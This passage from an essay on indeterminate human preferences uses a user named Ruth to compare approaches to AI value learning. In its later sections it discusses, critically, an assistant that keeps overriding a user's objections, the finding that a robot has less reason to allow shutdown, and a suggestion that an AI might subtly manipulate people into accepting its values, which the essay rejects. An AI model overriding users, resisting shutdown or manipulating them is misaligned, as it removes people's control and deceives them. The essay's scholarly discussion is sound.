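| Don't switch because a part that both lotteries share has changed | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
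| Don't switch because the same third lottery has been mixed into both | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Pick a lottery that gives better chances of a bigger prize, whatever size you consider | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | about 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

*The last three columns are shares of conflicts, not of people. In the remaining cases, people did something else.*

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations, though not necessarily all, are mistakes by people's own standards. The case is strong for the first three rules but weaker for the fourth, which Allais's choices break directly. Nobody gave up the fourth rule, but there were only 22 conflicts over it, and people left 41% of them unresolved.

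Someone can leave a conflict unresolved without having considered the rule and rejected it. The last rule in the table was the most popular, and hardly anyone would defend choosing a lottery that gives worse chances throughout. Yet people left nearly half of the conflicts with that rule unresolved, perhaps because they were tired or didn't see the problem. The same could be true of some of the people who kept breaking Savage's principle in 1974.

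Changing a choice to fit a rule isn't clear evidence either. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated part of the study online with 500 people, using the fifth rule and its opposite. A quarter endorsed the opposite rule. When people's choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they changed the choices to fit it in 31% of cases, whether it was the sensible rule or its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to less attentive participants. But the result suggests that some people revise their choices because they have already endorsed a rule, whatever its merits.

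The online participants also took a test of questions with tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the sensible rule in 36% of conflicts and gave up the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and gave up the rule in 30%. So people who were better at resisting a tempting answer were no more inclined to side with the rule.

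### Why the results differ from those of 1974

The difference arises partly because Nielsen and Rehbeck's 47% combines six rules, some of which have no respectable argument against them. For the rule about mixing in a third lottery, the figure is 34%. Payment doesn't explain the difference, because the replication of Slovic and Tversky's experiment also paid people for their choices.

The two designs also asked people to reflect on different things. Nielsen and Rehbeck presented each rule in general terms, with coloured circles standing for lotteries, before anyone saw a case in which it was hard to follow. Participants later faced a conflict with their own earlier decision, which Nielsen and Rehbeck see as an advantage because people were effectively taking their own advice rather than an expert's. But none of the participants read Allais's defence of breaking the rule, which persuaded more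 than a third of the people who read it in the replication. Slovic and Tversky presented arguments about particular choices to participants who hadn't committed themselves to any general rule.

Neither design seems neutral. People who approve of a rule about coloured circles may not realise what it will require when one option is a guaranteed fortune, and people who read a vivid argument about losing a million dollars may not notice how odd their pattern of choices would look in other settings.

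### Reconsidering retirement

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to imagine choosing investments for retirement, and 237 of them came back two to four weeks later to choose again. The students saw the same choice in different forms. For example, one investment paid $150,000 a year if a coin landed heads, and if it landed tails, a second toss decided between $108,000 and $52,000. Elsewhere, the same investment appeared as a 50% chance of $150,000 and a 25% chance of each of the other amounts.

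When a student had chosen differently in two forms of the same choice, the researchers showed her both answers and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. They also asked about pairs of answers that already matched, to test whether the question alone would make people switch. The students who came back made their answers consistent in 46% of the mismatched pairs, but changed only 1.9% of the matching pairs. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, these students went from showing 22.4% of the possible inconsistencies to 8.4%.

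One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Some students chose differently in a later decision depending on whether they had first turned down a safe investment. This affected 13.9% of the relevant choices at the start and 14.2% at the end. Someone who has given up a certain $100,000 a year may feel differently about settling for $72,000 than someone who never had the offer. Benjamin and colleagues accept that the difference may reflect a real preference, although turning down the safe investment made some people more cautious and others bolder.

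The students became much more consistent within a session, but their answers were only slightly more stable between sessions. Their initial choices in the two sessions agreed 68% of the time, and their final choices agreed 72%. Most choices had two options, so random answers would agree about half the time. Benjamin and colleagues take the increase as a sign that people were moving towards the same preferences each time. This is weak evidence, because someone can remove a contradiction by changing either answer and may change the other one next time.

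The students' explanations for their revisions are also ambiguous. In 46% of cases they said that they had made a mistake at first, but in another 38% they chose "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the principles, but the two imply very different things about what the students wanted beforehand. In the first case, reflection corrected an error, while in the second it may have produced a new want. Choice blindness is a reason to doubt that people can always tell which has happened.

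Even people who agreed completely on these principles would still want different things. A cautious investor and a bold one can both be fully consistent, and the principles don't determine how much risk either should accept.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

Deciding between a lonely friend and a neglected partner is more like making a moral judgement than choosing a lottery. Moral judgements can depend on the order in which people consider things, much as Ruth's did. For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave pairs of moral cases to professional philosophers and to other people. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can save them in one case by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other by pushing one person into its path. People who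 consider the push first tend to judge the two acts more similarly than people who consider the diversion first.

Order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else. It also affected which general moral principles they endorsed afterwards. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants always saw the rules before the lotteries, so they might have endorsed different rules if they had seen the lotteries first.

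In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This didn't reduce order effects, in which people's judgments depend on the order in which they see the cases. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue or said they already had a stable opinion about it.

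The wait was short, but some of these philosophers had thought about such cases for years, so the study may be better evidence about long reflection than the lottery experiments are. It doesn't show that all moral judgements are unstable. Trolley cases are famous because people feel pulled both ways, so the order of presentation should matter most for them.

### Reflecting in company

James Fishkin's deliberative polls give people more time and more arguments. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens and invite them to spend a weekend discussing policy. Participants receive briefing materials meant to be balanced, talk in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with one another. They then answer the survey again. A control group answers the same questions without attending, which helps researchers separate the effects of the weekend from those of the news.

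About 500 American voters took part in one such poll in 2019. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin and colleagues report that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply, while the control group changed little. The voters still disagreed about much, but the result is evidence that discussion can bring people closer.

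How much discussion changes people's opinions seems to depend on how settled those opinions were. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010) describes a poll around New Haven in which participants discussed a well-known dispute about an airport and an obscure question about sharing tax revenue between towns. Half started with the airport and half with tax revenue. The researchers surveyed them between the two discussions, so each half could serve as a control group for the other. Discussion changed opinions much more on tax revenue than on the airport. Many participants had probably never thought about sharing tax revenue, so they may have been forming an opinion for the first time.

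The views people reach on reflection also depend on who they talk to. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of liberal Boulder discuss issues such as climate change with one another, and had residents of conservative Colorado Springs do the same. People came to agree more with their own groups, but the two cities ended up further apart. Someone who observed only one city might have concluded that reflection leads people to agree.

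In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), people talked with a chatbot that gave them evidence against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But a lasting change of mind doesn't prove that someone has reflected well. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) that methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. These experiments concern factual beliefs and political opinions more than personal wants. A better test for wants would randomly assign people to equally accurate chatbots that raised the same considerations in different orders, then check whether people reached the same conclusions.

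### What a few hours of reflection can test

A few minutes or a weekend of reflection falls far short of the conditions that theories of idealised preference require. People who still disagree after an experiment might agree after ten years, and a new argument might again divide those who had come to agree.

Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't reach ideal conditions. They assume that getting closer to those conditions brings people closer to the preferences that matter, but accept that this could be false. Suppose Ruth wants to keep her Fridays, and would still want to after considering everything. If an experimenter stops her when she has thought only about her partner's Saturdays, she may say she would give up her Fridays. She would have reflected more but be further from her final answer. Benjamin and colleagues found no such reversals within a session, but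 they could easily have missed them in an hour or two.

Someone also has to decide what participants will reflect on. Slovic and Tversky chose the arguments, Nielsen and Rehbeck chose which rules to show, and the organisers of a deliberative poll approve the briefing materials and the experts. Even asking people for their reasons can have an effect. Benjamin and colleagues review experiments in which people who wrote down their reasons were less influenced by how a choice was worded. But Benjamin and colleagues also note that explaining their reasons can lead people to make worse decisions when the choice depends on feeling, and Ruth's decision about her friend may well be one of those.

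## What can a system aim at if there is no single answer?

At eleven o'clock, Ruth's assistant has to either lock the feed or leave it open, whether or not there is a fact about what she would want on reflection. Its designers therefore need a rule for acting when her wants can be read in several ways. They could have the assistant act only where the readings agree, or have it treat each reading as a possibility and ask her. They could also combine the readings into one set of wants, limit the assistant to small tasks, or stop using her preferences as the target. Each rule needs its own assumption, and changing that assumption can change whether the assistant locks the feed.

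### Acting where the readings agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) wanted to judge what makes a person better off when her choices conflict, without guessing at hidden wants. They rank option *x* above option *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. The ranking has to hold regardless of how the options are presented or when she chooses, because Bernheim and Rangel think such conditions shouldn't matter to anyone deciding on her behalf.

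Suppose Ruth can sleep, scroll or answer work email. The table shows what she picks from each set of options if she decides at eleven on Tuesday, and if she decides the Thursday before.

| Options | Deciding on Thursday | Deciding on Tuesday at eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep or scroll | Sleep | Scroll |
| Sleep or email | Sleep | Sleep |
| Scroll or email | Scroll | Scroll |
| All three | Sleep | Scroll |

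She never answers email when she could sleep or scroll, so both rank above email. She chooses sleep over scrolling once and scrolling over sleep once, so neither ranks above the other. An assistant that follows this rule has a reason to hide her email, but no reason to lock the feed or to leave it open.

One night Ruth's email happens to be open when she picks up the phone, and she answers messages until 1 a.m. Because she could have slept or scrolled instead, email no longer ranks below either, and the ranking is empty. As the assistant observes more of her choices, the rule can only remove comparisons from the ranking. If she chooses with any random error, she will eventually pick every option over every other, and no comparisons will remain.

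Smaller conflicts between a person's choices leave fewer questions open about what makes him better off. Suppose a student would pay up to £10 for a keyboard after seeing a low number, and up to £20 after seeing a high one. Whichever number he saw, buying it for £8 makes him better off and buying it for £25 makes him worse off. The answer depends on the number only for prices between £10 and £20. Bernheim and Rangel prove that as such inconsistencies shrink, their ranking approaches the one economists would normally use.

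They also prove that the ranking never runs in a circle, provided we know what the person would choose from every finite set of options. Offered two options at a time, someone might choose A over B, B over C and C over A, but she also has to choose when offered all three. If she chooses A, she has chosen it with C available, so C doesn't rank above A and there is no circle. No other ranking that respects all her choices distinguishes between more options.

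To draw more conclusions from the method, an economist has to exclude some choices. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude those in which the person misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look the wrong way and step in front of a car, but this doesn't show that they prefer being hit. If Ruth was answering email at one and thought it was still half past eleven, that choice could be excluded too. But she understands her options in both the Thursday choice and the Tuesday one, so this rule excludes neither. Asking her beforehand which should count produces another choice made away from temptation, and we would still need a reason to give that choice authority over the others.

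Critics object that the ranking decides too little and needs too much judgement. Sugden found the advice to live with the remaining ambiguity rather unhelpful. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) replies that the method can still put useful bounds on how much a policy helps or harms people, as it does with the keyboard. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that deciding which conditions shouldn't matter requires a judgement from outside the theory. Manzini and Mariotti, in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, would rather start from a model of how the person chooses, which could settle more cases but brings back the need for a rationality model.

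The method does not assume that a rational agent is hidden inside each person, an assumption that was Sugden's main complaint about attempts to correct people's choices. Thoma (2021) argues that the method can withstand Sugden's criticism if economists rethink why they defer to choices. Bernheim has since revised some of his views on this, though he still uses the same framework.

### Keeping several readings and asking

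An assistant could instead keep every reading of what Ruth wants and give each a probability. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, models a person and a robot who are both scored by the person's reward function. Only the person knows this function at the start, so the robot does well by learning about it from her. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recommends building AI systems this way. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them, and to let them switch it off.

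In the earlier example, an evening's scrolling was worth 5 to Ruth, and a rested day was worth 8, or 4 after she discounted it for the wait. Locking the feed gains her 3 if the discounting is a mistake, but leaves her 1 worse off if it is part of what she wants. If an assistant gives each reading a probability of 50%, the expected gain from locking the feed is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If asking Ruth would reveal which reading is right, the assistant could lock the feed only when that helps her, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it should ask, unless the interruption would leave her worse off by more than 0.5.

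The advantage of asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If it is 90% sure that the discounting is a mistake, asking gains only 0.1. In the extreme case, which Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference, a machine that has learned everything it can from people has no further reason to defer to them, even if it started from bad assumptions and has reached the wrong conclusion.

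In this case, asking Ruth doesn't show which of the two readings is right. Under either one, she would say "lock it" on Thursday and "open it" at eleven on Tuesday, and would scroll on the same share of nights. Nothing she says or does can therefore change their probabilities, and an assistant that starts at 50% will still be locking the feed after ten years, even while she objects, because it expected her to object under either reading. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by some of the same researchers, similarly found that a robot has less reason to let a person switch it off if she is prone to mistakes.

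Another assistant might start with a probability of only 20% that the discounting is a mistake. Locking the feed would then change Ruth's expected score by 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so this assistant leaves the feed open for the same ten years. By choosing the starting probabilities, the designers determined what each assistant would do before either had interacted with her. Those probabilities contain the normative assumption about which of her choices are mistakes.

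One can reply that this pair of readings is an unusually hard case. The host who wonders whether a guest likes the chips can find out by moving the bowl, and many everyday doubts about what people want can be settled in a similar way. For those doubts, keeping an open mind and asking is probably the best approach. Starting with a wide range of hypotheses also makes the designers less likely to have left out the true one.

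The approach works less well when wants are indeterminate. If nothing makes either reading of Ruth true, the 50% is only the weight the assistant gives each reading, not a probability. It can still be worth asking her in the afternoon whether the assistant may refuse her at night, since her answer gives or withholds permission. But the calculation above doesn't account for permission, so the designers would have to add it.

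### Building one set of wants out of the pieces

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observing people's behaviour isn't enough to distinguish what they want from the errors they make. Armstrong then proposed to state openly the extra assumptions needed to tell them apart. He explained his research agenda in a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*.

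The plan starts from what Armstrong calls partial preferences. Someone going to the cinema may imagine the evening with and without a friend, and judge it better with the friend. She is considering only that evening, so her judgement doesn't apply to most other situations. Armstrong assumes that people's wants are built from judgements like this, made inside their mental models of the world. Nobody has many of them in mind at once, so he would collect more by asking hypothetical questions, kept short to avoid influencing the answers. The experiments with random prices suggest that even a short question can influence them.

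A set of rules then combines these judgements into a single utility function. The rules remove or correct judgements that rest on false beliefs, and give less weight to judgements about very unfamiliar situations. A person's wishes about her own wants can also change the weights, so if Ruth wishes she cared less about the feed, her craving for it counts for less. On a Tuesday, that would probably be enough for the assistant to lock the feed. Default rules cover whatever she has no view about, so the procedure always gives an answer.

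By default, Armstrong adds up preferences about the world. He treats preferences about what kind of person to be as more fragile, and combines them so that none is left too unsatisfied, roughly as if only the least satisfied one counted. The table applies both rules to Ruth's Fridays, using invented scores.

| Plan | Score for her friendship | Score for her relationship | Sum | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
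| Keep every Friday | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Keep every other Friday | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Give up Fridays | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

If Ruth wants her friend to have company and her partner to have good Saturdays, her preferences are about the world, so the assistant adds the scores and helps her keep every Friday. If she wants to be a loyal friend and a considerate partner, it compares the lower scores and helps her keep every other Friday. She would probably accept either description of what she wants.

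This looks like a serious objection, since the answer depends on the rules and there is nothing to check the rules against. Armstrong accepts that he is constructing a utility function rather than discovering one. He aims for an adequate result, because people also have contradictory views about how to resolve their contradictions. In his view, the details of the rules shouldn't matter much, and the whole approach would have failed if a small change to them led to disaster. Ruth's Fridays pass that test, because she could live with either plan. *Full toy model for preference learning* works through the procedure for a simple imaginary agent, and in it Armstrong suspects there may be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

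He also wants the result to stay close to what the person wants now. He distrusts procedures that keep revising a set of values until someone who held them would approve of them, because the values could change a great deal before then. His plan therefore avoids some of the problems with idealised selves, but it means that a selfish person will get a selfish utility function.

Extending a partial preference to new situations can be very hard. One reader of the agenda said he valued happy conscious experience, but had no idea how to tell which unfamiliar physical systems were conscious, and couldn't see how machine learning would work it out. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't do this yet.

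People also dislike being told what they really want. Armstrong suggested that if the result was safe enough, we might want the AI system to subtly manipulate a person into accepting it. A reader replied that she would trust the system less if she found out about the manipulation. The reader seems right, and manipulating Ruth would also defeat the purpose of staying close to her original wants.

### Keeping to small tasks

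Christiano doubts that there is always one thing a person wants on large questions, such as how to balance her own welfare against other people's. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on Arbital, he contrasts two aims for an AI system. An ambitious system would learn someone's long-term values well enough to keep pursuing them after her death. A narrow one would learn her short-term goals, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It wouldn't adopt very different short-term goals on her behalf, though it might correct errors that she would recognise as errors. Where her wants are unsettled, the system would need only to do as well as a person would.

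This approach assumes that small wants are usually clear even when large ones aren't, which seems true of most errands. Ruth may not have decided how to divide her life between work and friends, but she knows she wants an alarm at half past six. At eleven at night, however, her small wants conflict too. That afternoon she was trying to get to bed on time, and now she is trying to find the next video. The assistant can treat the video as a lapse in the earlier task or as a new task, so it faces the original problem on a smaller scale.

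A capable human assistant in that position might mention the time and leave the rest to Ruth. The phone could sensibly do the same, without a theory of what she ultimately wants. But this does little for her if she ignores every reminder.

Christiano himself raises a different objection. Machines may eventually make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use that ability. A system that only helps with tasks its users already understand would waste much of it.

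He thinks narrow learning could still achieve a lot. A system could learn that its users want to stay in control of it, gain resources and understand their situation better. It could pursue those goals ingeniously while leaving people to decide what the resources are for. It could also help them deliberate by correcting errors in their reasoning, without knowing what they should conclude. Or people could use the system to carry out very sophisticated plans, one short-term goal at a time.

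The reply is promising, but its first part depends on teaching a machine what "meaningful control" is, and that is a broad concept. A system that pursues even a modest task single-mindedly may also have a reason to stop people from interfering with it. Christiano expects narrow learning to make very capable systems much easier to control, but admits that nobody yet understands the connection well.

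### Replacing preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should aim to follow the norms of their role. A hotel receptionist follows such a norm when she rings a guest at six because she promised to wake him then. She doesn't have to work out whether, all things considered, he prefers his flight to another hour in bed. Similarly, a system built for one task would follow the standards for that task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose that everyone with a stake in a system should help to negotiate its standards. They would reserve learned reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on a single scale.

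Norms can settle what to do when wants are unclear, but only if people agree about the role. A good friend may refuse to return the car keys to someone who has been drinking. A good waiter brings the pudding a customer orders, even if the customer said at the start of the meal that he was on a diet. An assistant like the friend may keep Ruth's feed locked when she objects, while one like the waiter should open it. AI assistants are too new for people to have an established view of which they resemble. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that people worked out the duties of doctors and lawyers over time and can do the same for AI assistants. Until people do, the assistant's designers will decide which role it follows.

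Edelman and colleagues want to keep values as the target but describe them in more detail. A preference ranks one thing above another but doesn't show whether the ranking comes from love, social pressure or addiction. They propose "thick" models, which would represent why a person cares about something and how it supports other things she cares about. If a user asks for help with her health, for example, an assistant might find out that she cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible.

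Such a model would probably give the same answers as most of Ruth's friends. It would treat her Friday conversations as part of caring about somebody and the Tuesday scrolling as a compulsion, so the assistant would lock the feed only on Tuesday. But someone first has to decide that the scrolling doesn't express a value, even though it may be the only hour she has to herself. Edelman and colleagues criticise theories of preference for borrowing such judgements from outside. They compare their own models to a grammar, which limits what can count as a value without telling anyone which values to hold. Their approach needs similar judgements, though they make these openly and many would be uncontroversial. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

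Because people disagree about values, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue in *A matter of principle?* (2025) that AI systems should follow principles that come out of a fair process. Such a process might produce the principle that an assistant may enforce a limit its user has set, as long as she can cancel it with a day's notice. Ruth's assistant could then lock the feed on Tuesday without deciding which of her choices shows what she wants. The principle would suit some users better than others, but a fair process is meant to produce rules that people with different values can accept.

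AI companies' documents combine several of these ideas. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, gives no single definition of what users want and leaves the model to balance a user's requests and aims against their autonomy and wellbeing. It tells the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. Interpreting requests this way keeps the model close to the user's narrow wants. For wellbeing, the constitution appeals to what people have long understood about being a good presence in someone's life, which is close to a norm for a role.

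An assistant could follow all of this and either lock Ruth's feed or leave it open, depending on how it weighed her autonomy against her wellbeing. Edelman and colleagues classify constitutions and similar documents as "values-as-text", because the documents leave a language model to interpret the words without any account of what values are. They expect vague principles to fail in new situations and need constant patching. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to predict what a system will do. But a more exact document would have to give an exact answer even where people's wants don't determine one.

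### Does the choice only move elsewhere?

Großmann argues that alignment, meaning that an AI system behaves in line with human values or intentions, is not well defined. People's values conflict and change, and AI systems may influence them, so those values don't provide a single, fixed target. He finds Gabriel and Keeling's proposal more plausible than the idea of one correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. The same objection applies to the other approaches, as Ruth's case shows.

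| Approach | What someone still has to choose | What difference it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Act where readings agree | Which of Ruth's choices count | If only Thursday's count, sleep ranks above scrolling; if only Tuesday's do, scrolling ranks above sleep |
| Keep probabilities and ask | The starting probabilities | At 50% the assistant locks the feed; at 20% it leaves it open |
| Combine partial preferences | The rules for combining them | She keeps every Friday or every other Friday |
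| Keep to small tasks | Which task she is engaged in | The assistant helps her get to bed or helps her find a video |
| Replace preferences | The role, the model of value or the process | An assistant modelled on a friend may refuse her; one modelled on a waiter may not |

Großmann is therefore right that a choice remains, but the target can be well defined once someone has made that choice. No fact makes 30 miles an hour the one correct speed limit for a village, and the council could reasonably have picked 25. Once it has picked 30, though, there is a clear answer to whether a driver is speeding. Similarly, once the woman planning a small wedding settles on forty guests, her brother knows which hall to book.

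Großmann's own standard for judging AI systems allows for this. He thinks we should judge a system against a target fixed in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what people could have known at the time. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The invention might well have matched its makers' intentions, but if transformers later caused great harm, anyone who judged by results would have to call the system misaligned in hindsight. A rule to lock Ruth's feed whenever she asked for it a day ahead and didn't cancel before noon meets his standard, because we can check whether the assistant followed it without knowing how she feels on Wednesday morning.

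He also accepts that systems can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. His argument is strongest against anyone who claims to have found the one target that human values determine, and weaker against designers who openly choose a target.

Some targets remain vague even after someone has chosen them. People could agree that an assistant should be good at its job and still have no way to test whether it was right to refuse a particular user's request. A target that depends on the user's consent is also less secure if the assistant can influence what the user consents to. Großmann says that managing conflicting objectives, in general, requires continuing normative choices. That is surely true, but people can follow a target that may later be revised, as drivers do with speed limits.

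Moving the choice can also help if it gives the decision to someone with a better claim to make it. Ruth can't see a starting probability in her assistant's code, so she would have trouble objecting to it. If the choice is instead a setting that keeps the feed locked until morning, even if she asks for it back, she can read what it does and decide in the afternoon whether to turn it on.
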